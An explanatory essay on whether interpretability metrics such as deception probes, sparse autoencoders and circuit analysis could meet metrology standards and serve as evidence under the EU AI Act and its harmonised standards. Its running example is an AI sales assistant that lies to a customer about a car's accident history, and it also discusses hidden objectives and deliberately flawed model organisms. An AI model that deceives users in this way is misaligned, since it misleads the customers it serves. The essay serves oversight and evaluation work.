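# Internal-representation metrics as regulatory evidence: what it would take

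## What internal metrics are and what metrology asks of a measurement

An internal-representation metric, or internal metric for short, is a number or verdict computed from a neural network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, or its activations, the values it computes while processing an input. A behavioural evaluation, by contrast, looks only at what a model outputs or does. Researchers build internal metrics to find out, for example, whether a model is being deceptive when its answer looks innocent. A regulator might want such a metric as evidence because outputs alone may not reveal a property such as a hidden objective.

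Metrology is the science of measurement. Metrologists have worked out what a number needs before people who did not produce it can rely on it, but AI research has adopted little of this work. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) describes AI evaluation practices as largely incommensurable and points out that researchers must infer properties such as capability or risk from indirect indicators, as psychologists infer intelligence from test items. Internal metrics start from values that a computer can record exactly, but that does not necessarily make deception easier to observe.

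### The instruments

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the current vector and information from earlier tokens to compute an adjustment, which it adds to the vector. Engineers call the running sum the residual stream. At a middle layer, it holds much of what the network has computed about the text so far, which is why many internal metrics start there. Below, h is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token.

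Suppose a car dealer uses a language model as a sales assistant. The dealer's instructions mention that a certain car has had an accident. A customer asks about accidents, and the assistant replies that there were none. A probe is a small classifier that takes in h and gives out a score for such a reply:

score = w · h + b

Here w is a vector as long as h, b is a single number, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. To find w and b, researchers collect replies labelled deceptive or honest, record h for each, and use a standard fitting procedure such as logistic regression to find the values that best separate the two groups. For example, if h had three entries instead of several thousand, h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5 would give a score of 0.6. If the analyst has set the threshold at 0.5, the reply counts as deceptive.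 The analyst must also choose the layer and how to combine the scores of all the tokens in the reply, often by averaging them.

The score has no unit. Doubling w, b and the threshold doubles every score without changing any verdict, so a 0.6 from one probe can't be compared with a 0.6 from another. The fitting procedure also doesn't distinguish deception from whatever else accompanied it in the labelled examples, such as a topic or a tone. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists this confusion of correlation with cause as the typical pitfall of probing, and advises researchers to follow a probe with an intervention on the activations.

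A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels at the start. Single entries of h tend to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to rewrite h as a much longer list of features, f, only a few of which are active on any one token:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), and then ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h while penalising the use of many features at once. The result is a handful of active features per token, each with a strength. People then look through the texts on which a feature is strongest and name it. An analyst might find a feature that is active when characters in novels lie, name it "deception", and use its strength on the assistant's reply as the metric. The name is an interpretation and can fit badly. Lan and colleagues warn that a feature may fail to activate on some instances of its supposed concept,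 which researchers call absorption.

With activation patching, researchers stop reading and start intervening. They run the model on two versions of a prompt, say the dealer's instructions with and without an order to close the sale at any cost. Assume that the model denies the accident only under the order. Researchers copy the activation of one component k, such as a layer or a part of one, from the run with the order into the run without it, and check whether the denial comes back. The patching score is

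Δ(k) = F(run with the copied activation) − F(same run without it)

where F might be the network's raw score for the next word "No" minus its raw score for "Yes". If F is −3 before the copying and +1 after it, Δ(k) is 4, and researchers usually take k to contribute to the denial. But as Lan and colleagues note, computing F from probabilities instead of raw scores can flip the ranking of the important components, and a badly chosen pair of prompts can push the activations into states that the network does not normally enter.

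Circuit discovery applies this kind of test to many components in order to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections that researchers hypothesise to produce a behaviour. Researchers treat the model as a graph and the candidate circuit as a smaller graph inside it, then measure how far the circuit's behaviour departs from the model's on a set of inputs. Each component of the circuit should also be necessary, meaning that removing it widens the gap. The resulting circuit describes a behaviour but doesn't provide a measurement for a single reply, and two competent teams can find different circuits for the same behaviour. Lan and colleagues recount a case in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study then showed that both were partly correct and that differences in method had made them incomparable.

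Of these tools the probe is the easiest to compare with an ordinary measuring instrument: an object goes in, a number comes out.

### Metrology on a shop scale

The terms metrologists use to describe a measurement, such as weighing a bag of coffee on a shop scale, come from OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), known as the VIM, which eight international organisations maintain jointly. Its companion, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), sets out how to quantify the uncertainty of a measurement.

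OIML defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". For the shopkeeper, that is the mass of the coffee. The scale's sensor responds to force, including the force from the bag, so the shopkeeper has to correct the reading to get the mass of the coffee alone. A definition also leaves some details open, such as whether moisture absorbed by the coffee counts. Metrologists call the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty, and in practice no measurement of that measurand can have a smaller uncertainty. It is trivial for coffee but could be the largest source of uncertainty in measuring deception.

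In metrology, calibration has two steps. To calibrate a scale, a shopkeeper first puts known weights on it and records the readings, then uses the relation between the two to correct later readings. If a 1 kg weight reads 1.002 kg and a 2 kg weight reads 2.004 kg, the scale reads 0.2 per cent too high, so a load that reads 1.002 kg has a mass of 1.000 kg. Machine-learning researchers instead call a classifier calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 70 per cent of the cases to which it gives a 70 per cent probability should turn out positive. A probe can pass that test on one data set even if nobody has compared it with an agreed reference.

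The known weights are measurement standards, which are objects with a stated value and a stated uncertainty. "Standard" can also mean a written specification, as in the harmonised standards of EU law. French has separate words for the two, *étalon* for the measurement standard and *norme* for the specification. Chemists often calibrate with a reference material, which is a material stable and homogeneous enough for the purpose, such as fish tissue with a stated dioxin content. They cannot calibrate with a material that has no assigned value, but they can test it repeatedly to see how much the results scatter.

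A shop's brass weight can be trusted because an inspector has compared it with better weights, a laboratory has compared those with even better ones, and the comparisons end at a national standard for the kilogram. A result is metrologically traceable when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference. Every link adds uncertainty. OIML gives the example of a 1 kg standard with an uncertainty of 3 micrograms; at the shop counter the figure may be a gram or two. In *Metrological Traceability*, the 2021 guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Possolo, Bruce and Watters stress that only a result can be traceable, not an instrument or a laboratory. They add that a traceable result can still be useless, because traceability does not limit the size of the uncertainty.

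The reference at the end of the chain can be set by convention. For more than a century, the kilogram was the mass of one metal cylinder. The reference for Rockwell hardness is a test procedure, and the reference for some hormone units is a preparation that the World Health Organization has designated. The vocabulary does not rule out a conventional reference for a property of AI models.

In OIML's definition, uncertainty describes the "dispersion of the quantity values being attributed to a measurand". *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) explains the usual form, y ± U. For example, the coffee weighs 1.000 ± 0.002 kg, where U is commonly twice the standard uncertainty and gives an interval with about 95 per cent confidence. The GUM allows two ways of estimating the contributions to uncertainty. In a Type A evaluation, the shopkeeper weighs the bag ten times and computes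 the standard deviation. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as the certificate of the brass weight or the display's one-gram steps. The GUM then combines the contributions into a single figure. Uncertainty is not the same as error, the difference between the measured value and the true one, which people can rarely know. Averaging does not reduce a systematic error, because a scale that shows 0.2 per cent too much does so in all ten weighings.

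Repeatability is how closely results agree when one person weighs the same bag more than once within a short time, on the same scale, in the same place and by the same procedure. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when other people weigh the bag elsewhere on other scales, perhaps by another procedure. The miscalibrated shop scale may have excellent repeatability, and only a second scale or a known weight will reveal its error. Similarly, an analyst who runs the assistant's reply through the same probe twice on one computer should get 0.6, or very close to it, both times, but learns nothing about deception from the second run.

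The shop scale shows 0 g for a pinch of salt, so a zero reading does not establish that nothing is there. Chemists therefore state a detection limit, which OIML defines by the risks of wrongly reporting a substance as present and of wrongly reporting it as absent, each set at 5 per cent by default. Anyone who uses a low reading to claim that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective, would need a similar limit.

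### Scores, verdicts and counts

The analogy is weaker for the verdict itself. "Deceptive" and "honest" are values of a nominal property, one whose values are unordered categories, like blood groups. The third edition of the VIM states that measurement does not apply to nominal properties, which are "examined" instead. Bilson, Cox and colleagues, most of them at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, observe in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) that the output of a machine-learning classifier is usually nominal, and that neither the VIM nor the GUM sets out how to evaluate its uncertainty. They propose that a classifier report a probability for every category, and that metrologists treat this distribution as the counterpart of the ± on a quantity. They also list sources of uncertainty in a fitted classifier, all of which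 apply to the dealer's probe: wrong labels in the training data, the choice of model, the fitted parameters, and inputs that do not contain enough information to settle the category.

Metrologists disagree about whether determining a qualitative property counts as measurement. Possolo and colleagues accept qualitative measurands, such as the base at a position in a DNA strand, identified as adenine with 93 per cent probability. In their view, such a result can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community accepts, but not to the International System of Units (SI). The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went out for a vote in April 2026, has a new chapter on nominal properties with entries for examination uncertainty, examination calibration and examination traceability. The objection that nobody can measure a verdict therefore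 looks increasingly like one about terminology, since demands for uncertainty, calibration and traceability apply even if the process is called examination.

Before the analyst applies a threshold, the score is probably no more than an ordinal quantity. OIML uses that term for quantities that are defined by a conventional procedure and whose values people can rank but not meaningfully subtract or divide. A reply that scores 0.6 ranks above one that scores 0.3, but that doesn't make it twice as deceptive.

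Counting avoids part of this problem. An analyst could count the deceptive replies among 100 from the assistant, and a count is a quantity. Possolo and colleagues discuss a laboratory technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white blood cells, give or take 8. They argue that such a count depends on a standard for what to count. Because neutrophils vary in appearance, that standard is a varied collection of reference images with descriptions. A count of deceptive replies would need a similar collection of agreed cases, including difficult ones such as half-truths and honest mistakes.

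### What an accredited laboratory must show

A customer can't inspect the chain behind every result, so accreditation bodies do some of the checking. They formally recognise that a laboratory is competent to carry out specific tasks, but this recognition alone doesn't authorise it to approve products. ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories*, contains the criteria. Its 2017 edition has separate clauses on method validation, metrological traceability and evaluating uncertainty. IAEA's *Summary on ISO/IEC 17025*, a training text on the 2005 edition, reduces the standard to those subjects.

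Validation is the hardest requirement for a probe to meet. In OIML's vocabulary, verification means providing objective evidence that something fulfils specified requirements, and validation adds that those requirements are adequate for an intended use. A laboratory with a sound procedure for measuring nitrogen in water has to validate it again before using it on human serum. Similarly, a probe that works on lies researchers staged in role-play would need to be validated again for sales talk. The laboratory must also evaluate the uncertainty of its results and connect them to suitable references. As an external check, ISO/IEC 17025 provides for proficiency tests and comparisons in which several laboratories test the same or similar items and compare their results.

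### Traceability and record-keeping

"Traceability" also has a more familiar meaning, the history of a sample, a document or an instrument, so OIML recommends the full term "metrological traceability" wherever confusion could arise. NIST (2010) repeats the advice in its own policy. In AI law and compliance software, the word mostly refers to this kind of history. The EU's AI Act, for example, links traceability to the automatic logging of events.

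Suppose the shopkeeper logs every weighing with the time, the clerk's name, and the scale's serial number and software version. An auditor could reconstruct any sale from years back, but if nobody ever put a known weight on the scale, every entry could still be 0.2 per cent too high. A developer can likewise store the model version, the prompt, the layer, w, b and the threshold behind each score, and anyone with access could then recompute the 0.6. The file would not connect the 0.6 to any reference for deception. Metrological traceability also depends on good records, but those records must document a chain of comparisons.

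### The deception probe against the list

Whoever supplies a result has to support the claim that it is traceable, and whoever uses it, or a conformity assessment body, has to judge that claim. Possolo and colleagues list what the supplier must have in place. Applied to the dealer's probe, their list comes to this:

| What the supplier needs | For the deception probe |
|---|---|
| A clearly defined property | A definition of deception under which different people would label the assistant's reply alike |
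| A complete description of the measuring system | The model version, layer, w, b, method of averaging and threshold |
| A result with an evaluated uncertainty | A figure that covers labelling, fitting and choice of data as well as scatter between runs |
| A complete specification of the reference | Replies or models whose deceptiveness someone has established without the probe |
| Continuing checks on the measuring system | Tests after every update of the model, since further training can shift the activations |
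| Continuing checks on the reference | Evidence that the reference cases still behave as they did, and have not leaked into training data |

A developer with access to the weights can already supply the description of the system, and good repeatability on one machine should be easy to achieve. The requirements in the other rows are harder to meet. Published deception probes come with performance figures on particular data sets, but these figures provide neither a definition nor a reference. How many of these requirements could a deception probe meet now, and which of the missing ones could a regulator do without?

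## What EU law and its harmonised standards ask for

The evidence a regulator needs depends partly on what the law requires. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has two sets of rules under which a company might present an internal metric as evidence. One covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. The other covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products. The car dealer's sales assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, but the model inside it may well fall under the general-purpose rules.

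The two sets of rules apply from different dates. The general-purpose rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Official Journal of the European Union published in July 2026. Its preamble attributes an unexpectedly heavy compliance burden partly to late standards. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules.

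The Omnibus also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider relying on exact wording from the 2024 text should check it against the amended text. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended text with the changes marked.

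### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

The Act contains no test methods. Its requirements for high-risk systems state a result, for example an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions. It runs as follows:

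1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standards organisations, stating which legal requirements the standards should cover.
2. Experts draft the standards. For AI they do so in JTC 21, a joint committee that two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but don't draft or vote.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which any stakeholder can comment, and normally then to a formal vote of the national standards bodies.
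4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request.
5. If the check is positive, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

Only the fifth step has legal effect. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to conform with the requirements that the standard covers, but no others. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on AI standards that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to authorities, who have to disprove conformity. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to articles of the Act. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

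Standards are voluntary. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the October 2025 draft of a standard on quality management, lists the ways a provider can show that it meets a requirement: cited harmonised standards, common specifications that the Commission adopts, other standards, or other technical solutions. CEN's example of the last is a maker of AI fall detectors that uses a method developed in-house, based on a thorough risk assessment. A company could present an internal metric, such as a probe, in the same way.

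Suppose a company sells banks a credit-scoring system built on a language model, and has fitted a probe meant to detect whether the model's activations encode an applicant's ethnic origin. The law permits this metric, but no cited standard specifies it, so the company itself has to justify the probe, including the choice of layer, the labelled examples and the threshold. If a cited standard did specify the test, the company could follow the standard, and an authority that doubted the result would have to show what was wrong.

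It may also be a long time before an authority reads about the probe. For most uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, Article 43 in its 2024 wording lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. The provider keeps the technical file, and an authority may ask for it only after something has gone wrong.

### Where a metric could enter the file

No requirement for high-risk systems mentions probes, features or circuits. Several could allow their use, though in different ways.

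Article 14 concerns human oversight. Under paragraph 4(c), in the 2024 wording, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. The credit-scoring company could give bank employees a display of the SAE features that were most active when the model rated an application, but it does not have to, because the article mentions interpretation tools only as an example. If an analyst has labelled a feature "unstable income" when it actually responds to part-time work, an employee who trusts the label will misread the rating, and the display will have made oversight worse. Article 14 sets no accuracy requirement for the tool itself, but someone still has to check the labels, because employees must be able to interpret the output correctly.

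JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's in-house science service, supports this reading. It describes oversight measures that include interfaces, staff training and technical aids for understanding a system's decisions. According to the brief, the standards are expected to set criteria for testing whether such measures prevent or reduce risks, with people taking part in the tests where needed. An interpretation tool would then have to pass a test of its effect on the overseer, and a high AUROC on a research data set doesn't measure that effect.

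Annex IV lists what belongs in the technical documentation. Point 2(b), as adopted in 2024, covers the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of its parameters. These are design specifications, so a developer can state what it designed the model to optimise for by describing the training objective, without examining activations. Researchers have begun to map circuits to Annex IV statements of this kind, but a circuit is a hypothesis about what training produced, which can differ from what the developer designed. If a model had a hidden objective, the developer's statement under point 2(b) could be true and still leave the authority unaware of that objective.

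Point 2(e) covers the assessment of oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers (the organisations that use the system) interpret its outputs. The display of features would belong here, along with the reasons for thinking it helps.

Two other parts of the annex come closer to metrology. Point 2(g) requires the provider to document its testing procedures, its test data and the metrics it used for accuracy, robustness and other requirements, and to include dated and signed test reports. Point 4 requires it to describe why its performance metrics are appropriate for the specific system, which is a modest version of what a testing laboratory calls validation. A company that submits a probe score would have to explain why the score suits credit decisions, and a figure from staged role-play would be weak support. Neither point requires a measurement uncertainty or a reference.

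Under Article 86, if, for example, a bank refuses someone a loan on the basis of such a system, that person can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission writes on its *AI Act* page that the law is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so people may struggle to tell whether it treated them unfairly.

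A bank would face practical obstacles in using an internal metric for this purpose, even though such a metric seems suited to it. The duty to explain falls on the bank, which may have no access to the model's weights, so the provider would have to build the metric into the product. The explanation also concerns one decision, and a circuit that accounts for the model's behaviour on average over a thousand applications may not account for that decision. SAE features or a probe at least give a reading for each application. Article 40's presumption of conformity does not cover Article 86, so a bank could not rely on a harmonised standard to establish that its explanation is meaningful enough. The bank can often meet the duty without an internal metric, by stating how much weight its staff gave the score and which facts about the applicant decided the outcome.

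### Accuracy, robustness and the metrology clause

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Internal metrics contribute little to showing that a system is accurate. Checking the accuracy of a credit score, for example, requires comparing it with who repays, and measuring activations can't replace that comparison.

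Robustness is different. For a classifier with one score per category, a provider can try to prove that small changes to an input x never change the verdict c:

f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other category j and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f_c is the score for category c, and ε is the largest change that the proof covers. The software uses the weights to compute limits on how far each layer's values can move, so this too is an internal metric in the broad sense. It has most of what the deception probe lacks: an exactly defined measurand, an ε on the same scale as the input, and a proof that a second laboratory with the same weights can check. Researchers have mostly applied the method to networks far smaller than language models, and for text it isn't obvious what counts as a "small" change, since replacing "employed" with "unemployed" changes only one word but ought to change the score.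 The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have already published a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029.

Article 15(2) of the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It must do this with stakeholders and organisations "such as metrology and benchmarking authorities". Metrology authorities include the national measurement institutes, which maintain the references for the kilogram and the volt. These institutes know how to organise comparisons between laboratories and characterise reference materials, and few AI developers have done either.

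The duty is still weak, because the Commission only has to "encourage, as appropriate" this work, with no deadline and no obligation to publish a method. A resulting benchmark would give no presumption of conformity unless a cited standard adopted it. The scope is also unclear, because the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. On a narrow reading, a deception score is a performance metric only where honesty is part of that purpose, which is easy to argue for a system that advises loan applicants but harder for one that only outputs a credit score.

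The Commission's most visible step on measurement under the clause appears to be its standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, which covers accuracy and robustness and relies on standards committees rather than measurement institutes. Article 15 as a whole starts to apply only in December 2027, but the Commission can begin earlier.

### What JTC 21 has delivered

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas by April 2025. After they missed that date, the Commission amended its request and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

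In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up the work, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments and on to the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, there would be no formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards by the fourth quarter of 2026.

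One harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, has completed the procedure. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the standard's reference. The European Parliament's briefing from two days later describes the other standards as still in development.

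EN 18286 concerns the company more than the product. It covers how a provider identifies legal requirements, assigns responsibilities, tests its systems, manages suppliers and monitors what happens after sale. A provider would run a deception probe under the standard's clause on verification and validation. But the presumption of conformity that comes with the standard covers the provider's quality management system, not the accuracy of its measurements. A provider can have excellent procedures for running a probe that detects something other than deception.

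Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development in July 2026 and named the major ones. The table below sets these against the ten areas of the Commission's request. The right-hand column shows what each document might mean for an internal metric, judging by its title.

| Area of the request | Main document | Possible bearing on an internal metric |
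|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | How to test that a safeguard, such as a probe-based monitor, works |
| Data governance and quality | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Quality of the labelled examples behind a probe |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Whether to record internal scores during use |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | What to tell deployers about a metric's limits |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | How to test an interpretation tool |
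| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | Evaluation methods, but not for language models |
| Robustness | None on the list | Unknown |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Little |
| Quality management | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 | Procedures for verification and validation |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | How an assessor should treat the evidence |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. The data sheet shows no document for robustness, but it covers only major items, so one may exist outside it. Earlier plans reserved a part of the 18229 series for accuracy and robustness together, but the three parts on the July list cover logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO and IEC are drafting the nearest item on accuracy for language models, ISO/IEC 23282, which covers evaluation methods for natural language processing. They have also published a technical specification on explainability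 and interpretability, ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025. Neither gives a presumption of conformity under the Act unless a European body adopts it and the Commission cites it.

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, for the Act's quality management requirement because its concept of risk was too different from the Act's. According to the JRC, international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A metric validated for protecting an organisation's objectives may need to be validated again for protecting individuals.

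JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to how all these documents fit together, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. The guide will be informative only and will give no presumption of conformity.

### What outsiders can learn about measurement

Most of the drafts aren't public, so nobody outside the committee can say whether prEN 18228 requires a statement of uncertainty, or whether prEN 18229-3 specifies how providers should test an interpretation tool. Three public documents give some indication of what the standards may require.

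In its brief, JRC expects the standards to help providers choose accuracy metrics and thresholds, measure accuracy reliably and report it according to best practice. For robustness, it expects criteria for measurement conditions. JRC concedes that standards may not be able to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every system, in which case providers would choose their own and show that the choice is appropriate. The brief's passage on accuracy doesn't mention measurement uncertainty.

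The second document is the checklist the Commission uses to review standards. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, a standard's text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence.

These criteria would be hard for an internal metric to meet, because a probe's result depends on settings that an analyst picks, such as the layer and the threshold. A standard that left these settings open would allow arbitrary choices. If it fixed them, it would probably fit only one family of models and might be out of date by the time the Commission cited it. JTC 21 faces the same difficulty with ordinary metrics. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and one of the main issues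 they found was the level of detail of the technical requirements.

The draft of EN 18286 is the third document, and the only one of the three that shows how the committee itself uses measurement terms. It takes its definition of validation from the metrology vocabulary, including the nitrogen example, and adds a note that the concept has no direct relation to the validation data sets of machine learning. The draft therefore keeps the idea that a method has to suit its purpose. But it defines "traceability" as the "ability to trace the history of the AI system", and "measurement" simply as a process to determine a value. Its definitions do not cover measurement uncertainty, calibration or metrological traceability. Under these definitions, the company with the ethnic-origin probe could satisfy every reference to traceability by keeping good records. The final text may differ from the draft,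 and other standards in the series may add what this one lacks.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Deception and hidden objectives are mainly a concern with the most capable general-purpose models, and there are no harmonised standards for those models yet. Article 40 allows for such standards, but the European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested any as of October 2026.

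Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the duties of providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must evaluate these models according to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks. Xinhua's report lists loss of human control among these risks, alongside cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The technical documentation must describe the evaluation strategy, including its criteria, its metrics and how the provider identifies limitations.

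The law calls for standardised protocols, but nobody has yet standardised any for this purpose. In the meantime, providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission endorsed in 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the law. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

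Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories should run evaluations that are at least state of the art and have a high level of scientific and technical rigour. The chapter divides rigour into internal validity (the result is sound within the test), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility. These terms come from experimental science, but they overlap partly with concepts in metrology. A deception probe has a problem of internal validity if it has picked up on the tone of its labelled examples, and a problem of external validity if it works on staged lies but fails on sales talk. In metrology, a chain of calibrations links a measurement to an agreed reference, and the Code has no equivalent of that reference.

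The Code's examples of evaluation methods include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (adversarial testing by people or other models), simulations, and studies of how much a model helps users with a dangerous task. These methods test the model's behaviour. The list also includes model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they could use these models to check whether an internal metric detects it.

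Probes and circuits are not among these examples, but the list isn't closed, so a signatory could submit a probe score as additional evidence. If internal metrics became a normal part of good evaluations, the phrase "state of the art" would make it harder for signatories to leave them out. For now, a company that omits them can point to a long list of behavioural methods. There is also no agreed format for reporting the uncertainty of internal metrics.

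The two sets of rules are therefore poorly matched to the need for internal metrics. High-risk systems will have detailed standards, mostly for questions that a bank or a hospital can examine through outputs and outcomes. Models whose outputs may mislead have a voluntary code instead. The AI Office has legal powers to evaluate these models, so it could in principle ask for internal evidence without waiting for a standard.

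### The dispute over how the standards come about

Committee members make the choices that would determine whether an internal metric is accepted, such as which tests count and how much detail to prescribe. The public mostly can't see these members' names or employers. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents. It also argued that large technology companies dominated the work.

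The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* explains that protecting fundamental rights requires the standards bodies to make discretionary as well as technical choices about how companies design and use high-risk systems. One discretionary choice is how many wrongly refused loans are acceptable, and a threshold in a test method would settle it without a vote in parliament.

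The Commission disputed the charge that industry dominates. It cited a survey, launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. A small-business association leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. But the Commission said that it had no official statistics, and that the committee's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so an outsider can't check the survey against a list of employers. A headcount also doesn't show who writes the text. The Commission acknowledges that publicly funded stakeholder groups still struggle with the years and money that participation takes.

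The European Commission and the European Ombudsman disagree about how far a 2024 court ruling on access to documents extends. In that ruling, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. A draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal publishes its reference, so the Commission argues that the ruling does not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. It adds that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. In a letter of 30 April 2026, which appears in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers documents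 from the drafting process. She asked for a meeting on what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the inquiry found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and had meaningfully reviewed their standards. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The office announced this two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). No reply from the Commission had been found by early December.

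The pressure for speed works against openness. CEN and CENELEC called the October 2025 measures exceptional and temporary, and insisted that the enquiry would remain open to all. But they also decided that if a draft skips the formal vote, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. For example, a national measurement institute might object during the enquiry that the draft on human oversight has no requirement to state uncertainty. If that draft skips the vote, the first edition could appear without the requirement, and companies will rely on that edition when the rules start to apply in December 2027.

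## How AI systems are evaluated now, and what NIST is adding

Most of the evidence about a model's safety now comes from behavioural evaluations, so an internal metric has to offer something they don't. The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program gives to the model and marks. A benchmark score is a count of correct answers, so it looks more like a measurement than a probe's score does. But evaluators don't always say what the count represents, and their error bars, if they give any, can be wrong.

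Much of the work on these problems comes from NIST. Its AI unit, originally the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The unit's guidelines are voluntary.

### Two meanings of one score

If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the 70 per cent may describe how well the model did on those questions or estimate how well it would do on all the similar questions someone could have written. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). In metrology, these are two measurands. The evaluator has to pick one before anyone can say how uncertain the 70 per cent is.

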